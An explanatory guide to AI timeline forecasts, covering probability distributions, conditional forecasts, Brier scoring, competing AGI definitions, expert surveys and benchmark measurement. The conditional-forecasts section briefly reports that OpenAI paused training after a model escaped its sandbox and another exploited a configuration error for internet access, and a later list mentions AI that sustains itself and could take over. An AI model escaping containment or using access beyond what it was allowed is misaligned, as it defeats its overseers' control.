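# How to discuss AI timelines: measuring progress, judging forecasters and setting research priorities

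## What is an AI timeline forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. The level might be software that does a programmer's whole job, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at practically everything. Forecasts in late 2026 range from next year to several decades away. People make them to help with decisions such as whether a student should begin a long doctorate, or whether a safety technique that needs ten years of work is worth starting.

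People are usually described as having "short timelines" or "long timelines", but what these labels mean has changed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years. Many people who expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years are now said to have long timelines.

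A handful of organisations produce most of the numbers that come up:

- METR evaluates AI systems. It measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can finish, and in November 2026 it estimated how fast AI is progressing inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.
- Epoch AI collects data on AI models and combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.
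- The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting itself and surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.
- Metaculus is a website that pools its users' probabilities on written questions.
- AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences.
- The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its members' own forecasts and revises them every few months.

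### Why a timeline is a distribution

Nobody knows when AI will reach a given milestone, so a forecast should spread probability over many dates. The example below is an invented forecast for one such milestone, dated December 2026.

| Milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
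| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| 2061–2100 | 6% | 96% |
| Never | 4% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2028. The cumulative probability reaches 10% in 2027, 50% in 2031 (the median) and 90% in 2060. Someone with this forecast could therefore truthfully claim a two-year or five-year timeline, or say that the 2050s are possible.

The mean is not useful here because, as the forum note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, any probability on "never" makes it infinite or undefined. If we drop the 4% on "never" and spread each remaining block of probability evenly over its years, the mean is about 2037, six years after the median, because a few distant dates raise it a lot. According to the note, most people who quote a number probably have the median in mind. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which makes the timeline sound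 shorter for the same beliefs.

Most published timelines have this lopsided shape, with an early peak and a long tail to the right. One reason is that a step can take decades longer than expected but can save at most the time it was expected to take. Another, which the AI Futures Project gave in a reply to a reader, is that projected growth in computing power and the research workforce slows over time, which spreads the later probability over more years.

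Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is probably the best-known holder of short timelines. Forethought describes his forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and some time after 2050. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. (These figures predate November 2026, when he shortened his forecasts.) Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring nearly two thirds of his probability.

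Forecasters who name a year also risk being held to it. By the time *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median, and the group meant the scenario to illustrate how things might go if they happened early. Many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Forethought expects many people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly.

A forecast's median moves later whenever time passes without the event, even if the forecaster has not changed their mind. Suppose the milestone in the table has not arrived by the end of 2027. The forecaster removes the 10% on that year and scales up the remaining 90% to total 100%, which moves the median from 2031 to 2033. A median that moves *earlier* therefore reflects a real change of view. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, AI that a leading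 company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the turn of the year and April 2026.

A distribution can also be either a model's direct output or a person's overall judgment, and the two can differ. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's model, run with Brendan Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, partly because of factors nobody had thought of, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Forecasters call the adjusted distribution an "all-things-considered" view, and it is usually wider than the model's.

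Some people give a single point on the curve. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in late 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. This is a good way to state a timeline, as long as everyone knows whether "by 2028" means by the start of the year or by the end. In the invented table, the probability is 10% by the start of 2028 and 24% by the end.

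### Conditional forecasts

When AI arrives depends partly on what people do about it, including whether developers pause training, as OpenAI did in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and the pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days hardly matter to a forecast measured in years, but a longer pause would, and people are still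 debating whether to have one. The newsletter issue *AI #197*, from early December, covers a second essay on pacing AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

A conditional forecast gives a probability that applies only if something else happens. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on some milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. Two people who quote 60% and 44% may seem to disagree but have the same views about the technology and the politics, because one is giving the conditional forecast and the other the unconditional one.

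Even professional forecasters have been unclear about whether their timelines allow for non-technical slowdowns. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their supplementary materials implied they had allowed for such slowdowns, while some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They settled on forecasting what happens if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. By November, the wording in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had become "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Presumably an eleven-day pause is compatible with that assumption and a two-year pause is not, but it is unclear where the cutoff lies.

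A conditional forecast does not necessarily show what effect the condition would have. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a forecaster asked in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes simply because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, so it would not show a voter how Democrats affect the economy.

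The condition "no slowdown" has the same flaw. Governments and companies are more likely to step in when AI is moving fast and looks dangerous, so AI is more likely to have stalled in the futures where nobody steps in. A forecaster who takes the condition literally should therefore push the date somewhat later. Most people asking the question want to know how soon the milestone would come if everyone kept going, and "as fast as is technically feasible" is closer to what they mean.

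Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition fails. Prediction markets handle this by refunding the bets. If governments halt AI development in 2027, for example, every forecast that assumed no slowdown becomes void.

### Settling and scoring a forecast

A resolution criterion is the written rule for judging whether a forecast came true. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), objects that Benaich gave no definition of AGI to grade it by. The omission is odd because the report's grading is otherwise strict. It marked its previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, under the rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Lee notes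 that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a definition that specifies a level of performance (above the top tenth of professionals), a range of work and a maximum cost of five times a person's.

A usable criterion names an event, a deadline and a source that will settle it. "Will Epoch AI's published table show a model with an index score of 180 or more on 31 December 2027?" does this, though a careful author would add what happens if Epoch rescales the index first. One respondent to *Quick polls on AI timelines* said that a forum poll on when things will get "crazy" was fine as a casual exercise but would never resolve unambiguously. Even a precise rule can diverge from what the asker cared about, and Astral Codex Ten complains about the gaming of resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus. Anyone quoting a forecast from such a site should read the rule as well as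 the headline.

With enough settled questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration by seeing whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on one in twenty predictions made at 95%. Calibration alone is also an easy test to pass, because someone who answers 50% to every question passes whenever half the events happen.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and boldness in the right direction. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all *N* questions:

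Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast three invented questions, all with the same deadline.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a stated index score? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will a government order a halt to a training run? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
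| Will a company release its next flagship model? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.07 | | 0.27 |

Ben was closer than Ana on the index and the government order. His overall score is still much worse than hers, and worse than that of someone who said 50% throughout, because squaring the errors gives a confident miss so much weight. If the company had held its model back, Ben would have beaten Ana, with a score of 0.005 to her 0.14. One release decision reverses the ranking, which is a good reason to distrust any forecaster's reputation that rests on a few forecasts.

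Squaring also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Timelines are hard to score this way. The natural approach is to treat a timeline as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each year, but only the questions about early years can be settled soon. If the milestone in the first table doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecaster scores 0.01 for that year, and someone who had said 60% scores 0.36. The first forecaster may still have put most of their probability on later years, which nobody can grade yet.

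### What to settle, and in what order

People discussing AI timelines need to settle six questions, in this order: which event they are discussing, how to measure progress towards it, how to get from those measurements to a date, whose forecasts deserve weight, what any remaining disagreement is based on, and what anyone should do differently as a result.

People tend not to say which event they are forecasting, because everyone in the discussion assumes they already know. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, lists some possibilities: a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, AI research running without humans, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Some of these could happen years apart.

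In one example from November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Largely on that basis, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI) would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but objected that they concern the automation of AI research. He argued that people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that is excellent at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Someone who asks only "is AGI coming in 2027?" will mistake this disagreement about the next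 step for one about METR's numbers.

Leaving the event vague causes similar problems for the later items on the list. A measure of coding ability is directly relevant to the Automated Coder but only loosely relevant to the automation of all office work. A trend line gives no date until somebody specifies the level it has to reach, and nobody can compute a forecaster's Brier score without a criterion for whether the event happened. Vagueness is most harmful when people use the forecast to make decisions. An official deciding when AI companies must tighten their security needs a date for the automated researcher, while one preparing for mass unemployment needs a date for the automation of office work. If both plan around a date for "AGI", one of them may act years too early or too late.

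## Which event should be forecast if nobody agrees what AGI is?

People have defined AGI by how AI compares with human workers, how it scores on cognitive tests, how it affects the economy, and what a company would choose to do once it had such a system. A forecaster can use any of these definitions, but they all leave details open, and settling those details differently can often shift the forecast date by years.

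### Comparisons with human workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, and an average accountant is much easier to beat than the best one. Nor does it specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of tasks, or whether physical work counts. If physical work does count, AGI also requires good robots. What the definition requires also changes as AI improves. Once software can translate contracts for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of the economy and other work makes up a larger one.

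In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single AGI threshold with levels. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. These levels specify which humans a system is compared with but leave open which tasks it must do, so two people can both forecast Expert AGI for 2030 and disagree about whether it must be able to run a two-month project.

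The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most complete definition of this type. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", based on human performance in 2025. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. This definition is hard to meet because it covers every such occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but couldn't do one desk job would fail.

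The institute's panelists forecast that event only indirectly. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and then the year in which they would expect this. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question to the same panel for asking what panelists will say when readers want to know what will happen. It also mentions the defence that people sometimes answer more honestly when asked about others. A footnote on the institute's page describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This sets a higher standard of skill than the question does, and probably a lower standard of breadth, so two accurate second-hand reports could give different definitions.

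Metaculus relies on named tests. For its question on "weakly general" AI, a single system has to:

- pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's);
- score 90% on sentence puzzles that need common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

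The limit on SAT papers is awkward, because training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten. The site's harder question, on the first general AI system, requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, have the robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on a set of knowledge questions and a set of programming problems.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's definition of AGI is both too strict and too loose. The criteria include robotics, which lags behind, so AI might be doing remote jobs or scientific research before it can satisfy them. But they don't test long projects or new scientific insight, so a model could also satisfy them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

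### A battery of cognitive tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It measures this using ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
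|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving it accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (AGI Score) | 27% | 57% |

Each ability divides into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, consists of five subjects worth 2 points each, and speed consists of ten skills worth 1 point each, including drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train on the test, but two graders can reach different totals. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain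 for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so forecasters using this scale have no official starting point for the current generation of models.

The battery covers less than "human-level" might suggest. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that it omits six physical or sensory abilities that are in the underlying theory, such as touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out to measure the mind separately from the body, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. But a score of 100% is a higher bar than "human-level" suggests, because it requires mastery of everything tested, which is more than most people with a degree could manage.

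The equal weights are also a choice. Adding up points allows a system to make up for having no long-term memory by being good at mathematics. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and uses a generalised mean of the *n* ability scores *s*:

AGI*ₚ* = ( (1/*n*) × Σ *sᵢᵖ* )^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another gets 62.5 at *p* = 1, 50 at *p* = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 40 at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By his figures, GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average and 24% on this measure, while GPT-4 scores 27% and 7%.

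These numbers are partly arbitrary too. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on that number. Still, the same test results put GPT-5 either more than halfway to AGI or about a quarter of the way, depending on how they are averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

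The battery has at least produced a checkable forecast. Adam Khoja, one of the battery's creators, gives a 50% chance of an AGI Score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He first gave these figures in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in them. A system could still miss half the points for memory storage and reach 95.

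### Economic effects and company decisions

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This avoids arguments about intelligence, but it doesn't settle how soon the transition has to follow. Suppose the systems of 2026 would transform the economy over thirty years if AI progress stopped today, and those of 2029 would do it in three. Two people who expect the same things to happen could still disagree, one concluding that transformative AI already exists and the other that it is three years away. The date also depends on laws, electricity supply and how fast firms reorganise.

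OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a simpler economic test, which defines AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check whether an AI had passed this test, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

For its Automated Coder milestone, the AI Futures Project instead asks whether a company would choose the AI over its human software engineers if it could have only one. The two together might still do better than either alone, so a company could reach the milestone and keep all its engineers. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is defined the same way. Outsiders therefore can't tell from hiring figures whether either milestone has been reached, and a company may use the system internally for months before the public sees it. The comparison is still sensible for a forecast about AI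 research, because it depends on how good the AI is at the work and not on whether a company is willing to lay people off.

The project's next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues describe it both as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Even these two descriptions could come true at different times, because some white-collar jobs might depend on the few tasks that "virtually all" leaves out.

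### How far can wording move a date?

The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, reached 50% in 2116.

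Taken literally, these are almost the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also take over every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

The gap has shrunk a little. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports on the latest round of the survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, 56 years apart. A year of AI progress had moved the HLMI date five years earlier, so the choice of question made about eleven times as much difference. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possibility is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of a surgeon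 or a plumber and what could go wrong. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, 1,580 in all. People at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Readers usually hear only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the other, and combines the two questions into one estimate. Reports can also get the definition wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI in this survey as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That milestone is much easier than the one in the survey, and readers of the review might think researchers expected to wait until 2047 for it.

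### Forecasts in late 2026

The table compares forecasts that people were still citing in late 2026. It includes a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), and the dates on Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of July.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | SAR: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
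| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Khoja in Khoja and Hiscott, Oct 2025, since reaffirmed | AGI Score of 95 or more | None stated | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: four named tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system: includes robotics | None | October 2032 |
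| Cybernews survey in Playtech, Oct 2026 | AI at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | None stated | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
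| AI Impacts survey in Portfolio, Dec 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Undisrupted science, if worded as in 2023 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey in Portfolio, Dec 2024 | Every occupation automatable | Same | 50% by 2098 |

Judging by the two AI Impacts rows, wording alone could account for most of the spread in this table. But in some places, the definition that should be harder to meet has the earlier date. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so it should be harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet its date is eight years earlier.

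The gap between the institute's experts and Lifland and colleagues is much bigger. The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely, so their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. They gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. This estimate is rough because the published figures are medians across many people. The most confident of Lifland and colleagues have a median before 2028 for TED-AI, about thirty years earlier, even though TED-AI has to beat top experts and not just the 90th percentile.

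Some of the gap could come from the other terms of the question. The institute's system has to be on sale, meet a cost limit and convince most of a panel. The panel's question also allows for a slowdown, and the panel answered it six months before METR's study of Anthropic. If all of this accounts for ten years, which seems generous, about twenty years of real disagreement remain. The estimate's weak point is that the institute asked about occupations, and the AI Impacts respondents gave far later dates when asked about occupations. The institute could test this by asking half its panel about tasks instead.

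People also disagree when the wording is identical. In August, three AI Futures Project forecasters predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive, using the same definition and assumption about slowdowns. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed most about how late it might arrive, with 90th percentiles of April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

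Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The answers about work are harder to compare, because a nurse and a programmer are forecasting different events.

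### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think the forecasts are too late because AGI is already here. *Nature* published a piece in February 2026 arguing that the best current systems should count. In the Cybernews survey in October, 22.3% of respondents (only 23 people) agreed that AGI exists. Respondents disagreed about both the present and the future, even though they all had the definition in the table. According to Playtech, 52.4% of them thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

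Critics' replies depend on which definition they prefer. On the Hendrycks battery, GPT-5 was far from AGI because it couldn't store new memories. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition makes the claim very hard to defend, since failure in a single occupation refutes it. Even Lifland and colleagues, who have some of the shortest timelines, treat AI that beats top experts across the board as still to come. High scores on a test with "AGI" in its name don't prove the claim either. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3 in September, the organisation that runs the test said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI.

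Much of this dispute is about what the word "AGI" means. Two people can agree on everything today's models can and can't do, and still disagree about whether that amounts to "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A quick way to check is to ask both of them to name tasks that a current model will fail at next week. If they name the same tasks, they have no disagreement about AI that a forecast could settle.

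### Narrow milestones and what they miss

One response is to stop forecasting AGI and ask about particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it, including:

- AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic;
- AI that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- AI that can keep itself running indefinitely, obtain resources and defend itself;
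- AI that can do the whole of AI research and development and build markedly better successors;
- AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

A biosecurity official needs a date for the first of these, which may come well before anyone's date for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* similarly argues that future systems could be good enough to help automate AI research whether or not anyone calls them AGI. The order of the milestones and the gaps between them are useful too. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2028 and automated office work in 2029 should plan very differently from someone who expects ten years between them.

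Defenders of the broader terms reply that a crisp milestone can miss what people care about. For example, the date when AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs depends on the last jobs needed to reach that threshold. Those might include jobs where the law requires a human signature or clients insist on dealing with a person, which could delay the date by a decade without making AI any less dangerous or useful. A planner may instead want to know when AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, because safety work has to be finished before then. Nobody has a good test for that, and people might argue for years about whether it had happened. But a planner who uses the remote-jobs forecast instead still has to forecast how the two dates are related.

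Because the term is vague, "AGI" is also becoming less useful as the forecast dates get closer. When human-level AI seemed thirty years away, it made little difference whether that meant matching the median worker or the best one, but the distinction matters a lot to someone choosing between 2027 and 2030.

Forecasters can deal with both problems by forecasting the date of a milestone that people can check, then estimating how long before or after it the important event will come. That estimate may be little more than a guess, but stating it lets other people challenge it. Without it, a forecaster could predict the milestone accurately and still give a planner bad advice.

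### How to write a usable question

A question is ready to forecast when its author can answer all of these:

- What does the system have to do, and which people does it have to match: average workers, the top tenth or the best in the world?
- Does physical work count?
- How much may it cost, and how much human help may it have?
- Does it have to exist inside a company, be on sale or be in wide use?
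- What is the exact deadline?
- Who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if the evidence is secret?
- Which slowdowns would make the forecast void?
- What probability is the forecaster giving?
- Which decision depends on the answer, and how closely does the event track what matters for it?

Anthropic's best-known forecast fails most of these. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this testable by specifying that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all of AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do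 any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. Anthropic had written in some places that it expected powerful AI and in others that it could arrive, so the author had to guess the company's probability and chose about 50%. The author's own figure was around 6%.

Redwood Research considered AI research the easiest of the three to judge, at least for company employees. Here is one way to turn that part into a full question:

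> Before 1 July 2027 (UTC), will Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind have an AI system, released or not, that could carry on the company's AI research without human help at least as fast as its human researchers could without AI, using the same computing power? Three outside evaluators, named in advance and given access to the company's systems, will decide by majority vote by 31 December 2027. If they can't get enough evidence, the answer is no. The question is void if any of the three companies stops training its most capable models for more than 90 days in total before the deadline. The forecast probability is 50%.

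A pause as short as OpenAI's eleven days in the autumn would not void the question. The answer would help an official set a deadline for tighter security at AI companies. A forecaster who gave 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. One who gave 6% gets 0.004 if the answer is no and 0.88 if it is yes.

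## What do benchmarks and capability indices measure?

People who agree on which event they are forecasting still need to know how far AI is from it, and most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers treat the score as a sign of some broader ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that research communities typically adopt a benchmark as a shared way to compare models.

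Benchmark developers write or collect tasks and decide how to grade them. A program can check whether a number matches or whether code passes a set of tests, which is objective but can give zero to a correct answer in the wrong format. An AI model can grade essays and reports, but it may be biased or inconsistent. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post that describes these trade-offs, adds that scores depend on how many tries a model gets. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt, independently of its other attempts. It scores 70% with one try, 99.8% if one success in five tries is enough, and 17% if it has to succeed all five times. OpenAI used the strictest of these rules for a spreadsheet benchmark in November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly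 on all five attempts, so its score on a single try is probably much higher.

### Why a percentage is a poor ruler

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-curve. Scores hardly move at first because nearly every task is too hard, then climb quickly, then flatten when only the hardest tasks are left. A percentage point therefore represents much more progress near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

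Log-odds correct for this. If *p* is the share of tasks a model solves, its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. At 2%, the model solves one task for every 49 it fails, so its log-odds are ln(1/49), or −3.89. At 4%, it solves one for every 24 it fails, so its log-odds are ln(1/24), or −3.18, an increase of 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.39. This increase of 0.81 is only slightly larger, although it covers five times as many percentage points.

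| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 0.70 |

Someone who looks only at percentages may think a benchmark is out of reach when models are already making steady progress on it.

Log-odds have problems too. They suit scores that can range from 0% to 100%, but random guessing averages 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Log-odds are also very noisy near 0% and 100%. The current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has only 43 problems. Getting 42 right instead of 41 raises the log-odds by 0.72, about as much as going from 2% to 4%.

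### How long do hard benchmarks last?

The three benchmarks below were all very hard for AI when they came out.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles that people can often solve in minutes | March 2025 | Close to zero | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
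| ARC-AGI-3 | Interactive environments, all of which people can solve | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-2 score comes from Buntz's *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Buntz warned that the companies had reported such figures themselves. The score is a year old, so current models presumably do better. The 98% and 99.9% come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the launch score for FrontierMath Tier 4, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, published the 0.5%.

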